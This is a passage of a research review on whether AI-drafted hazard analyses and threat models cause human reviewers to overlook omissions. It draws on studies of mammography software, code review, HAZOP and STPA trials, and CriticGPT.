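Breast screening offers a more direct test, because readers of mammograms (breast X-rays) have to find signs of cancer themselves. Computer-aided detection software marks places on a mammogram that might contain a cancer, and a person then decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. A cancer that the software fails to mark is like a hazard that the AI-drafted threat model leaves out.

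*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) reports a study in which 20 readers examined 60 cases with the software's marks. Half the cases were cancers, many of them deliberately chosen because the software had missed them, either by marking the wrong place or by marking nothing. The readers did so badly that the researchers ran a second study to find out whether the cases were simply too hard. In that study, 19 other readers examined the same cases without the software.

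| Cases | Correct decisions with the software | Correct decisions without it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cancers marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| 11 cancers with marks only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| 9 cancers with no marks | 21% | 46% |
| 12 healthy cases with marks | 92% | 87% |
| 18 healthy cases with no marks | 94% | 88% |

Six experienced readers then reviewed the 30 cancers, and their answers suggested that six were probably impossible to see on a mammogram. With those six excluded, readers recalled 33 per cent of the unmarked cancers with the software and 54 per cent without it. For cancers with marks in the wrong place, the figures were 55 and 67 per cent.

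These comparisons avoid the scoring problem that exaggerated some of the fixation results, since both groups had to find the same cancers, but they are weaker evidence than a randomised experiment. The readers without the software recalled more women of every kind, including healthy ones, so they may just have been more cautious, which could account for part of the gap. But the gap was 25 percentage points for unmarked cancers and only 9 for correctly marked ones, and the smaller gap could be chance. The group that used the software also included more radiologists (12 of 20, compared with 6 of 19), so a lack of qualifications is unlikely to explain its poor results.

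Alberdi and colleagues suggest that some readers saw no marks, assumed that the case was normal and searched less carefully. Other readers may have noticed something suspicious and then dismissed it because the software had not marked it. Siddique draws the same distinction between a hazard that an engineer never thinks of and one that the engineer drops. The second possibility matters because the readers were told in training to examine the films as usual before looking at the software's output. If they did, the missing marks must have affected at least some decisions after the readers had examined the films themselves.

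Readers had some reason to rely on the absence of marks. All 20 had used the software in an earlier trial, where each set of 60 cases contained only one or two unmarked cancers, compared with nine in the new set. Of the ten readers who returned a questionnaire afterwards, four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five thought its marks were more useful because there seemed to be fewer distracting ones. The absence of marks also helped readers avoid needless recalls, as the results for healthy cases show.

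This kind of narrowing is easy to miss, as the earlier trial shows. Fifty readers examined 180 cases, which included 60 cancers, with and without the software. Its marks had no significant effect on the proportion of cancers recalled or of healthy women correctly not recalled. But the software had missed only about 16 of the cancers, so a result averaged over all 60 could hide a drop in recalls among those 16. The later studies cannot show how many cancers the software would cause readers to miss in an ordinary clinic, where both cancers and software failures are much rarer than in the test set.

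Some software shows its findings only on request. In *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support*, nine readers could select a place in the image and see whether the software had found anything there. A reader with this system cannot conclude from a lack of marks that an image is clear, but might still dismiss a suspicious place after checking it and learning that the software found nothing.

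### Missing the second abnormality

Even without software, radiologists tend to overlook a second abnormality after finding a first, an effect they call "satisfaction of search." Experimenters can test for it by adding an artificial nodule to some copies of a chest X-ray and comparing how often readers report another abnormality that is present in every copy.

Eye-movement recordings have shown readers continuing to search after the first find, and sometimes looking directly at the abnormality they fail to report. The problem is therefore not always that people stop looking, as the name suggests, and more time would not always solve it. A first find may change what a reader is looking for, or make a fainter sign seem less important.

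A draft with thirty hazards could have a similar effect, since the reviewer starts with thirty hazards already found. But readers in these experiments usually find the first abnormality themselves, so a reviewer who lists hazards unaided could also become satisfied with their own list. They might find a dramatic fraud and stop before considering duller problems, such as wrongly refused refunds.

### When an existing comment helps

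Software developers routinely check each other's code, and most review tools show them earlier reviewers' comments. Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) expected these comments to direct people towards some bugs and away from others, and tested this in *Primers or Reminders*.

Each of the 85 developers in the experiment reviewed one of two pieces of code. Each piece contained three planted bugs, two of one type and one of another. About half of the developers saw a comment pointing out one of the two bugs of the same type, as though another reviewer had left it. The researchers recorded whether each developer found the other bug of that type and the bug of the different type.

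In the first piece of code, the comment was about a possible crash if the program received an empty value as input. Reviewers seldom check for this because they assume that whatever supplies the input has already checked it. In the second piece, the comment was about a mistake in handling an unusual case, which reviewers normally look for.

| Bug to find | Developers who saw the comment | Developers who did not |
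|---|---|---|
| First code: same type as the comment | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| First code: different type | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| Second code: same type as the comment | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Second code: different type | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |

Seeing the comment about empty values made reviewers much more likely to find another bug of that type. None of the other differences was statistically significant. Spadini and colleagues concluded that existing comments remind reviewers of bugs they would otherwise overlook, without distracting them from other bugs. They saw no reason to hide comments from later reviewers.

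The evidence that the comment worked as a reminder is much stronger than the evidence that it did not distract developers from other bugs. In both pieces of code, developers who saw the comment found the different type of bug less often. Across both, 63 per cent of those who saw the comment found the bug, compared with 71 per cent of those who did not. With so few participants, these results are compatible with anything from a drop of about 28 percentage points to a gain of about 11. Spadini and colleagues argue that a larger study would have found at most a trivial effect. But if the fall from 82 to 67 per cent in the first piece of code were real, it would matter a good deal in a safety review.

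A single comment is also very different from a finished threat model. The developers knew that the earlier reviewer had mentioned only one bug, and the instructions asked them to continue the review and find as many defects as possible. Nothing suggested that anyone had already searched the rest of the code, whereas an AI-written code review with many comments might give that impression. The researchers also excluded people who had skipped or skimmed the task, who may be the most likely to rely on someone else's findings in real life.

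The developers' own accounts were a poor guide to what the comments did. Half of those who found the second bug in handling unusual cases said the comment had influenced them extremely, but it made no reliable difference to how many people found that bug. The designers of peanut shellers also misjudged what had influenced them, as they thought a restrictive drawing had helped.

### Updating or redoing a plant's hazard analysis

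Chemical plants and refineries face a practical version of this problem. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration requires plants that hold large quantities of highly dangerous chemicals to update and revalidate their hazard analyses at least every five years. The team doing this can revise the old analysis or start again.

A team that updates the analysis starts with the existing document, checks what has changed in the plant and which accidents or near misses have occurred, and corrects the affected entries. Redoing the analysis means going through the plant section by section with empty worksheets. At each section, the team might ask what would happen if the flow stopped or reversed, or if the pressure rose too high, and trace the consequences again.

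Updating an earlier hazard analysis costs less than starting again and takes less of operators' and engineers' time. It also keeps knowledge that might otherwise be lost, such as a retired operator's explanation of why a certain valve must never close first. Updating makes most sense when the original analysis was thorough and little has changed. Teams have more reason to start again when the original was poor or used a method that no longer meets the plant's standards, or when many small modifications have together changed how the plant works. They also have more reason to do so after several updates, because by then perhaps nobody on the current team has worked through the plant from the beginning.

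Updating an old analysis is also more likely to preserve an omission than starting a new one. Suppose the original team never considered what would happen if the cooling water and the electricity failed together. Five years later, the plant has a new pump. The team reviews every entry about the pump, but nothing in the old document or the list of changes points to the double failure. A new analysis gives the team another chance to notice it, although it may also lose something that the first team knew. To guard against that, a team can finish its new analysis and then compare it with the old one.

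These are practical reasons, not measurements of how many hazards each approach finds. They show that engineers can value an old list and still choose not to start from it. The choice is slightly different when an AI drafts the list, because a fresh draft contains no history of the plant's accidents unless somebody has supplied it.

### What makes narrowing more likely

The mammogram marks and the code comments had different effects partly because an omission meant something different in each case. The screening software examined every image, so a missing mark looked like a judgement that nothing was wrong, whereas a colleague's single comment implied nothing about the rest of the code. An AI-drafted threat model with entries under every heading is more like the screening software, because it can look complete even if the AI never considered some parts of the system. A few loose suggestions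 would be less likely to give reviewers that impression.

The kind of hazard on the list matters too. The comment about empty values pointed reviewers to a problem they usually ignore, and they then found another example of it. Similarly, the trained eagle led people to more original ways of protecting an egg. Listing a hazard that reviewers already look for would probably add less.

Headings affect what people notice even when they list no specific hazards. Students who saw the full fault tree attributed 14 of every 100 failures to the ignition system, but those who saw only "all other problems" in place of three branches made little allowance for ignition failures. The general warning that the list was incomplete did not make up for the missing heading. A narrow set of headings may therefore do more harm than a short list of examples under broad headings.

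Some hazards also fit under no single heading. Slovic and colleagues describe a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama that damaged all five emergency core cooling systems because the cables controlling them ran too close together. A reviewer who checked each cooling system on its own could have found all five satisfactory. Lists organised by component make such failures easy to miss unless the reviewer also asks what the components share.

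Finally, narrowing seems more likely when a reviewer cannot easily tell whether a possible hazard is real. A developer who suspects that an empty value will crash a program can trace the code to find out. But a mammogram reader who sees a faint shadow has to make a judgement, and the absence of a mark can make them less likely to act on it. Many hazards of AI systems also require judgement. A reviewer may suspect that the refund agent will treat some customers unfairly, have no quick way to check, and leave the hazard out because the draft doesn't mention it.

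## What do AI-drafted hazard lists leave out?

The harm from narrowing depends on how much the draft omits. In the earlier invented example, where the AI listed 30 of 50 hazards, the reviewer found four fewer of the other 20 after reading its draft. If the AI had listed 45, the same narrowing would have meant finding one fewer of the other five. With a nearly complete draft, narrowing would be a minor problem unless the few missing hazards were severe.

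### HAZOP and STPA

Researchers have mostly tested AI drafts on two established methods of hazard analysis. One is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which comes from the chemical industry. A team goes through a plant section by section, combining guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" with properties such as flow and pressure. For "no flow" in a pipe that carries cooling water to a reactor, the team asks what could stop the water (a failed pump), what would happen then (the reactor overheats) and what safeguards exist (a temperature alarm). The team records the answers in a worksheet.

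The other method, STPA, examines commands rather than pipes, and Tetteh and colleagues' tool follows it. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* lists four ways a command can be unsafe: it is not given, it is given when it causes harm, it comes at the wrong time, or it lasts for the wrong length of time. The refund agent could fail to pay a refund the company owes, pay one it does not owe, pay before the customer has returned the goods, or keep paying a monthly credit after it should have ended.

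Neither method covers parts that are missing from the diagram. Chen and Fleming (2026), in *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document*, tested how well language models identify the parts. They built a dataset from 100 patents and asked models to list components such as sensors and actuators. A single request recovered 65.6 per cent of the components on average. Merging the answers to four separate requests for the complete list raised this to 92.1 per cent. An analysis based on a single request would therefore miss about a third of the components, along with every unsafe command involving them.

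### Similar worksheets with few valid scenarios

In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama and Gemini) the same plant diagram and instructions, then compared the resulting worksheets with one prepared by experts. All four models scored above 86 per cent for similarity to the experts' worksheet, yet only 19 to 37 per cent of the models' scenarios were valid.

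Both results can be true because they measure different things. The similarity figure is an F1 score, which combines how much of the model's worksheet matches the experts' with how much of the experts' worksheet the model reproduces. Two worksheets about the same plant will share equipment names, headings and stock phrases such as "high pressure", so they can look alike even when the reasoning differs. Suppose the experts write that closing a tank's outlet valve raises the pressure inside, and a model writes that closing the inlet valve does. Only one word differs, but the model's scenario is wrong. Shared wording of this kind is probably why the scores diverge so much.

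Neither figure measures how many real hazards the models missed. Gemini wrote the most scenarios, 34.3 per worksheet. At the validity rates that Lee and colleagues report, between 7 and 13 of those would be valid, but the experts might have listed many others. The gap in the safeguards was more obvious, because the models mostly proposed procedures, such as telling an operator to check a gauge. A reviewer might have to add much of the physical protection.

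### Early trials of STPA

The first trials used much weaker models. In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) asked ChatGPT 78 questions about a water heater, such as whether turning on the heating element too early could make the water dangerously hot. ChatGPT said something correct and useful in 64 per cent of its answers and made an error in 59 per cent. The share of incorrect words rose from 11 to 36 per cent as the researchers added valves and a heat exchanger.

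The analysts wrote the questions, so the trial tested whether ChatGPT could assess a possible hazard, not whether it could find one. They also told ChatGPT that there were no other dangerous events, because it otherwise described some, such as the water freezing.

Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, came closer to measuring omissions. They compared the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT identified with lists that human experts had published for a car's automatic emergency brake and a system that manages electricity demand. When asked for the whole analysis at once, ChatGPT found some unsafe actions that the experts had not listed but missed some that they had. It found everything on the experts' lists and more when guided through the method one step at a time. It did best when experts examined each answer before asking the next question.

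The wording of the prompt also mattered. With a template built around STPA's own terms, a higher proportion of ChatGPT's answers were correct, but it correctly identified 1.5 fewer unsafe actions per command than with a general prompt. A prompt can therefore make a draft more accurate but less complete, and a reviewer who found few mistakes in the draft would have no sign of the omissions.

In *Welcome Your New AI Teammate* (2024), Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues automated as much of the hazard analysis for self-driving cars as they could, but still considered expert review crucial.

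### A bank full of known flaws

Experts' lists have gaps too, so they are an imperfect test of completeness. Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, instead used two applications deliberately built with security flaws for people to practise on. The larger one imitates a bank with AI customer support and has 63 known flaws. The researchers gave diagrams and descriptions of it to a threat-modelling tool they had built on GPT-5, and an expert checked which flaws the tool's threats covered. The researchers also tested a Microsoft tool that works from a fixed library of threats.

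| How the threat model was made | Flaws covered | Flaws missed |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's tool | 35 | 28 |
| GPT-5 tool, data flow diagram only | 46 | 17 |
| GPT-5 tool, some project documents added | 54 | 9 |
| GPT-5 tool, further documents added | 52 | 11 |
| Results with some and with further documents, merged | 58 | 5 |

These results are the best available guide to how much an AI-drafted threat model omits. Given only the diagram, the tool missed 27 per cent of the flaws. If reading that draft cut the share of those missing flaws that a reviewer found from 40 to 20 per cent, the reviewer would find three or four fewer flaws, or one fewer with the merged draft.

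The true omission rate for a new system could well be higher. The expert counted a flaw as covered if any threat described either the flaw or the condition that made it exploitable, so a fairly general entry could count. These public applications may also have been in GPT-5's training data, although the researchers renamed them. All 63 flaws concern security, so the test doesn't show whether the tool would notice that a bank's chatbot gives bad advice to customers who write poor English. Newer models outperform GPT-5, though, and may miss fewer flaws.

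Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026) report less encouraging results in *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*. They had eight models sort threats to 5G phone networks into standard categories, such as spoofing (pretending to be somebody else) and tampering. Larger models generally did better, but not consistently, and not by enough to make threat modelling reliable. Sorting threats is a narrower skill than finding them, but a threat put in the wrong category can make that category look covered when it is not.

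### AI reviewers compared with human reviewers

Another way to find out what AI misses is to have it review documents that people have already reviewed. Two studies from 2026 did this and got almost opposite results.

Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, studied instruction files, which tell AI coding agents how to work on a software project. They collected 1,912 concerns that human reviewers had raised about changes to these files and ran three AI review tools on the same changes. Each tool recovered between 1.3 and 3.9 per cent of the concerns. The largest group, 648 concerns, was about missing content, such as a command the agent would need. Each tool recovered between 5 and 27 of those.

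The same gap appeared in comments that reviewers left in ordinary use. Missing content accounted for 24.6 per cent of human comments and 5.4 per cent of AI comments. Spelling and layout accounted for 2.8 per cent of human comments and 19.0 per cent of AI comments.

Wu (2026), in *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?*, compared AI comments on 20 computer architecture papers with the comments those papers had received from human reviewers. The AI recovered 576 of the 687 human comments, or 84 per cent, including 139 of the 145 major ones. Of the 111 it missed, 6 were major, 64 moderate and 41 minor. (Wu describes the missed comments as mostly minor, but more than half were moderate.)

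| | Yang and colleagues | Wu |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Changes to agents' instruction files | Research papers |
| AI reviewers | Three tools, scored separately | Ten AI reviewers with different priorities, scored together |
| Amount of comment | A third of one tool's reviews had under 600 characters | 94 comments per paper |
| What counted as a match | The same concern, backed by an exact quotation | A similarity of at least 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
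| Who judged the match | Two people | The AI model that also wrote the reviews |
| Human comments recovered | 1.3 to 3.9% | 84% |

Scoring explains part of the difference. Wu counted an AI comment as a match even if it only took a related angle on the human's point. A similarity of 0.65 or more meant the two comments made essentially the same point, and the published distribution implies that between half and three-quarters of the matches scored that high. Counting only those would lower the recovery rate to between 42 and 63 per cent, still far above 3.9 per cent.

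The number of comments matters too, since a reviewer who makes 94 comments has many chances to match a human one. When Wu used four AI reviewers instead of ten, they made 38 comments per paper and average recovery fell from 85 to 72 per cent. In the longer reviews, about 29 comments per paper matched nothing a human had raised. Some of those may have been valid, but an author would still have to check them.

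The task is probably the biggest cause. Yang and colleagues note that AI tools do much better on ordinary code, citing a benchmark where individual tools recovered 20 to 32 per cent of the target comments. Many concerns about instruction files depend on knowing the project, such as whether its developers have abandoned a practice or ever wanted a particular rule. The tools had access to all the project's files, but developers may never have written these things down. A research paper, by contrast, contains most of what a reviewer needs, and reviewers ask many of the same questions about every paper.

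A threat model needs both general and local knowledge. Qi and colleagues distinguish risks that are widely documented but easy to overlook in a particular system from risks that only the people who work on that system know about. For the refund agent, hidden instructions in emails are widely documented, so an AI draft will probably include them. But suppose one of the company's warehouses records returned goods two days late, and the agent refuses valid refunds in the meantime. The people who work with that warehouse may be the only ones who know about the delay. If AI drafts mostly omit local hazards like this one, any narrowing of the reviewers' search would do more harm, because the company's own reviewers are the people best able to find those hazards.

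Missed concerns can also be important. Yang and colleagues found that the person who had proposed the change acted on 71 per cent of the concerns that all three tools missed, where the outcome could be traced, and on 55 per cent of those that a tool caught. Wu's AI reviewers, however, caught nearly all the major comments, so a reviewer cannot assume that the hazards missing from a draft are minor, or that they are severe.

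### Whether different models omit the same things

An overseer could merge lists from several models, which works best if the models omit different hazards. As with a person and an AI, multiplying the miss rates gives the combined miss rate only if the omissions are independent. In Adamov and colleagues' test, the two runs with added documents missed 9 and 11 of the 63 flaws. Independent runs would have shared one or two misses, but these shared five.

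In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in research papers and had six models look for them using the same reviewing software. The best model, GPT-5.5, found 71.6 per cent of the errors, and all six together found 83.3 per cent. The table compares the four studies that allow this calculation. Its fourth column multiplies the reported miss rates.

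| Study | What was combined | Missed by each | Missed by all, if independent | Missed by all, in fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adamov and colleagues | Two runs with different documents | 14% and 17% | 2.5% | 7.9% |
| Chen and Fleming | Four requests to the same model | 34% on average | 1.4% | 7.9% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Six models | 28% to 67% | 0.7% | 16.7% |
| Yang and colleagues | Three review tools | 96% to 99% | 92% | 93% |

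Merging lists helped every time, but in the top three rows it left far more gaps than it would have if the lists' omissions were independent. Some of the overlap in omissions must come from items that are hard for any reviewer, human or AI, and some may come from similarities in how companies train their models. These figures don't show how much each contributes. If a second model adds nothing, that is weak evidence that the first model's list is complete.

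Yang and colleagues say that their three tools missed largely different concerns, but this is true only of the 132 concerns that at least one tool found. All three tools missed the other 1,780 of the 1,912. This overlap does not show that their omissions were strongly linked, because each tool missed at least 96 per cent of the concerns, so nearly all their omissions would overlap anyway.

A weaker model may add nothing to what a stronger one finds. Tetteh and colleagues used four models to analyse their own hazard-analysis tool, then searched the results for keywords belonging to 21 themes. The best model covered 17 themes, and the other three added none. The measure is crude, since a keyword can appear even where the model hasn't identified a sound hazard, and the models' instructions already mentioned the themes.

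Models that work from the same description also miss what it leaves out. Tetteh and colleagues' tool can have several models vote on an analysis, but a shortened description of the tool omitted this feature. The keyword search then found nothing about voting in the resulting analysis. Merging lists from ten models would not help if all ten had read descriptions with the same omission.

A single model may also show something like design fixation. Chen and Fleming argue that once a model forms an early interpretation of a document, it largely keeps searching within that interpretation and cannot reliably recover what it first left out. They give this as a reason to make several separate requests instead of asking a model to extend its first answer.

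Changing the viewpoint may help more than changing the model. Wu's software also suggested a reason for each missed comment. In 92 of the 111 cases, none of the ten AI reviewers had been set up to consider that aspect of the paper. In the other 19, a suitable AI reviewer had read the paper but had not raised the point. For the refund agent, an overseer could request separate lists from the viewpoint of a fraudster, a warehouse worker and a customer who writes poor English, though someone would first have to think of those viewpoints.

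## Do reviewers find what an AI's draft leaves out?

An AI's draft can omit a great deal and do little harm if its readers find the rest. There is no experiment on threat models, but code review is a fairly close substitute, because researchers have planted problems in programs and counted the ones reviewers find with and without an AI's draft.

### Code reviews with and without a draft

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 issues in 12 short programs, such as a to-do list and a noughts-and-crosses game. Some were bugs, such as a number converter using base 8 instead of base 16. Most were flaws that made the code harder to maintain, such as duplicated passages or comments that misdescribed the code.

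Twenty-nine developers, with an average of 11 years of programming experience, wrote 72 reviews, 24 under each of three conditions. In the first, they had only the code. In the second, they started from a review by GPT-4 and could delete, reword or add to its comments. In the third, they started from a review that listed every planted issue and nothing else. The experimenters had prepared this review themselves but told the developers that an AI had produced it.

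| | No draft | GPT-4's draft | Complete draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the draft (average) | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues in the final review (typical) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines of code with a comment, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Time taken (average) | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Reviewer's confidence, out of 5 (average) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

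GPT-4's drafts contained 42 per cent of the planted issues on average. Developers who read them finished with a median of 50 per cent, no more than developers found without a draft.

The drafts made the final reviews longer because developers kept most of what GPT-4 had written. Tufano and colleagues put the share at 89 per cent, though the average counts (7.1 of 8.8 issues) suggest about 81 per cent. But many of these points were minor. Two developers from outside the experiment rated severity from 1 to 3, giving the planted issues an average of 2.2 and the other issues GPT-4 raised an average of 1.6. The drafts also did not save time, since developers had to read each comment and check it against the code. The differences in time and confidence were small enough to be due to chance.

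### How many of the missing issues did readers find?

The figures allow a rough estimate of the off-draft detection rate. If readers kept every planted issue that GPT-4 had listed, they started with 42 per cent and added another 8. GPT-4 had missed 58 per cent, so readers found

(0.50 − 0.42) ÷ (1 − 0.42) ≈ 0.14,

or about one in seven of the issues missing from the draft.

Comparing this 14 per cent with the 50 per cent that developers found without a draft would exaggerate the narrowing, because the 50 per cent is a share of all the issues, including those GPT-4 caught, which may have been easier for people too. Tufano and colleagues do not report what share of GPT-4's missed issues developers found without a draft, but the table shows what that share would have to be for developers to find half of all the issues.

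| Issues on GPT-4's list that developers find unaided | Issues missing from the list that they must then find | Fall if readers of the draft find 14% of the missing issues |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 36 points |
| 70% | 36% | 22 points |
| 90% | 21% | 7 points |
| 100% | 14% | None |

In the last row, the extreme case, unaided developers find everything that GPT-4 finds, so the draft neither adds to the issues they find nor causes them to miss any. In every other row, the draft supplies some issues that developers would have missed. Since the two groups found the same number of issues, developers who read the draft must have missed as many others that they would have found without it. Developers who find only half of the issues overall probably miss some of those on GPT-4's list, so the experiment suggests some narrowing, though how much is uncertain.

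This estimate could change a lot for two reasons. First, it subtracts a mean (42 per cent) from a median (50 per cent). Some programs had only one or two planted issues, so a review of one of them could only score 0, 50 or 100 per cent, and the mean for the final reviews could well differ from the median. If that mean was 55 per cent, readers found 22 per cent of the issues missing from GPT-4's list, and if it was 45 per cent, they found only 5 per cent. Second, readers may have deleted some correct comments. If they kept 81 per cent of the planted issues on GPT-4's list, the same proportion as for its comments in general, they must have found about 28 per cent of the missing ones. Part of the apparent narrowing would then be due to readers rejecting correct comments. Tufano and colleagues have published their data, so a researcher could count how many missing issues readers found instead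 of estimating it.

A comparison using the complete draft shows no narrowing. That draft listed only the planted issues, about four per program. Its readers reported 9.6 issues on average, 4.0 from the draft and 5.6 that it omitted. Developers with no draft reported 7.7, of which about two would have been planted issues and 5.7 were issues the complete draft omitted. However, the omitted issues were mostly less serious than the planted ones, and nobody had established beforehand which of them were real. Readers of the complete draft also seem to have spent longer on the task. A draft with four accurate points may leave people freer to look for other issues than one with nine points of mixed quality, though the experiment was not designed to test that.

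Tufano and colleagues base their warning mainly on where developers commented. Those without a draft together commented on 484 different lines, 263 of which nobody in the other groups mentioned. Those with GPT-4's draft commented on 371. Individual developers commented on about as many lines with a draft as without, so the difference comes from how much their reviews overlapped. Some overlap is inevitable when several people receive the same draft and keep most of it, so the overlap alone doesn't show that they searched less widely for issues of their own.

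The experiment is also small. According to its statistical model, GPT-4's draft had almost no effect on a developer's chance of finding a planted issue, but the margin of error is wide. If unaided developers find an issue half the time, those who read the draft might find it anywhere from about 33 to 66 per cent of the time. GPT-4 is now an old model. A current one would probably list more of the planted issues, leaving developers fewer to find, but they might trust it more and search less.

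As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication with newer models. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), an October paper on AI code reviewers, still cites one controlled study to support its caution about over-trust, and that study's findings match those of Tufano and colleagues. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) leaves experiments on how people and AI reviewers can work together for future work.

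### Policy experts with an AI's list of topics

Picking out the main topics in interviews takes more judgement than reviewing code, so it is more like listing the hazards of a new system. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) asked four policy experts to list the topics in interviews about AI policy in India. Two worked without AI. The other two received a list of 22 topics from GPT-4 and transcripts in which it had marked where each topic came up.

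The pair without AI agreed on a joint list of 27 topics, and the pair with AI agreed on 12. Much of this gap arose when the experts merged their lists. On their own, the experts without AI had listed 14 and 21 topics, and those with AI had listed 14 and 12. The pair without AI then kept every topic either of them had listed, while the pair with AI cut their 20 distinct topics to 12. The shorter list may also be tidier, and with only two people in each group, personal habits could explain much of the difference.

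The second pair spent most of their effort grouping or removing GPT-4's topics and seldom came up with new ones. All four experts then agreed on a final list of 20 topics, five of which did not appear in GPT-4's list in any form. One of the five was policing and surveillance, which the experts insisted on keeping even though it took up only a small part of the interviews. An AI's threat model could likewise omit a rare but severe hazard, and a reviewer who only grouped or removed existing entries would not add it.

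In a second task, the experts labelled each paragraph of four other interviews with topics from the final list. For each interview, one expert worked unaided and another could see GPT-4's labels. Choi and colleagues report the share of GPT-4's labels that each expert also used, and the share of each expert's labels that GPT-4 had also used. These shares imply how many labels the experts assigned that GPT-4 had not, which the table shows per 100 GPT-4 labels.

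| Interview | Expert working unaided | Expert who saw GPT-4's labels |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24 | 16 |
| 6 | 29 | 26 |
| 7 | 26 | 8 |
| 8 | 45 | 26 |
| Average | 31 | 19 |

Both columns include only labels that GPT-4 left out. Experts who saw its labels added fewer of their own than unaided experts did in all four interviews, and nearly 40 per cent fewer on average. But there was no answer key to check the labels against. Some of the labels that unaided experts added may have been mistakes, or GPT-4 may have suggested better ones.

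The experts also worked more than twice as fast with GPT-4's labels, at 225 words a minute compared with 96. They may have added fewer labels because they read less carefully, rather than because the labels changed what they could notice. If so, making reviewers spend as long on a draft as they would working without one might help them find some of what they would otherwise miss.

### AI critiques for OpenAI's reviewers

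OpenAI pays contractors to judge ChatGPT's answers, and many of those answers contain code with errors that are hard to spot. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model called CriticGPT to write critiques of such code. When contractors wrote critiques with its help, the answer box was prefilled with CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, edit, delete or add to.

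Contractors often kept CriticGPT's comments unchanged or deleted them, but they added their own less often. Raters who did not know who had written each critique judged whether it left out any clear and severe problem. On this measure, contractors with CriticGPT's help did substantially better than contractors alone, but no better than CriticGPT alone. The assisted contractors' critiques were more accurate than CriticGPT's, with fewer trivial complaints and invented bugs.

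Critiques that contractors wrote with CriticGPT were no more complete than the model's own, although they should have been more complete if people reliably found what it missed. This has at least three possible explanations. Contractors may have searched less because CriticGPT had already filled in the critique box. They may have added some real bugs but deleted others, cancelling out the gain. Or they may have had little to add, since CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than contractors did by themselves. McAleese and colleagues do not report how many of the bugs CriticGPT missed were found by contractors with and without its help, a comparison that would separate these explanations.

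They also tested how much a critique can add, using answers from ChatGPT's training data that one person had already rated flawless. When CriticGPT identified a problem in one of these answers, they showed people its critique. In 24 per cent of these cases, people agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6 per cent of the time. This may mean that overseers are good at rejecting an AI's false alarms and can benefit a lot from its true ones, but that neither ensures that anyone looks for what the AI left out.

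### Judging threats and imagining harms

Security analysts sometimes receive a list of possible threats and have to decide which are real. Mbaka and Tuma (2024), in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*, planned an experiment on whether advice from a language model helps them make that judgment. Participants would read about a routine software task, such as updating code on GitHub, and judge a list of threats, half of them real and half bogus. In one bogus threat, an attacker without any privileges adds code to a project, which GitHub's protection rules would block. Some participants would have ChatGPT's advice, some a diagram of how data moves through the system, some both and some neither.

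Mbaka and Tuma had run only a pilot with 41 master's students when they registered the plan. The results from professionals do not appear to have been published as of December 2026. A later paper, *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats* (Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), reports results from 98 students, but it tests diagrams, not AI advice. Even the planned experiment would provide little evidence about narrowing, because participants judge only threats that are already on the list.

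Studies of harm-suggesting tools come closer to an open search, and their results are more encouraging. *Farsight* (2024) describes a tool that suggests possible users of an AI application and harms they could suffer. In its main test, 42 employees of a large technology company spent ten minutes listing the harms of an email summariser. They then examined a system for detecting abusive text, using the tool, a simpler version of it, or a written guide. Finally, working without help, they spent ten minutes listing the harms of an article summariser.

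People who used the full tool listed 2.4 more harms for the article summariser than for the email summariser, and people who used the simpler version listed 3.0 more. Those who used the written guide listed about as many as before. The tool also seems to have changed how people searched. At first most started from technical failures, such as a wrong summary, but afterwards more started from who would use the system and for what. One participant combined two of the AI's suggestions about the abuse detector, one about online moderators and one about hate groups, and realised that moderators might receive death threats.

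So AI-written harms can teach people how to look for harms in general. But the participants had no list for the article summariser, so they had nothing on that topic to fixate on. A reviewer with a draft about the refund agent has to look for what that draft leaves out. When *Farsight*'s users worked with an AI-written list about the same system they were reviewing, they reported about four more harms than people with the guide, but that total includes AI-written harms they had only selected, so it doesn't show whether they found more or fewer of the harms the AI had missed.

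The experiment with *Privy*, the tool that drafts privacy risks, has the same gap. Twenty-four people who were not privacy experts assessed product ideas, some with the AI's suggestions and some with an ordinary template that followed the same steps. Thirteen privacy experts judged the risks from the AI-assisted group to be more relevant, more severe and more clearly described. But the experts were judging the risks each assessment contained, so their ratings don't show whether it omitted an important one.

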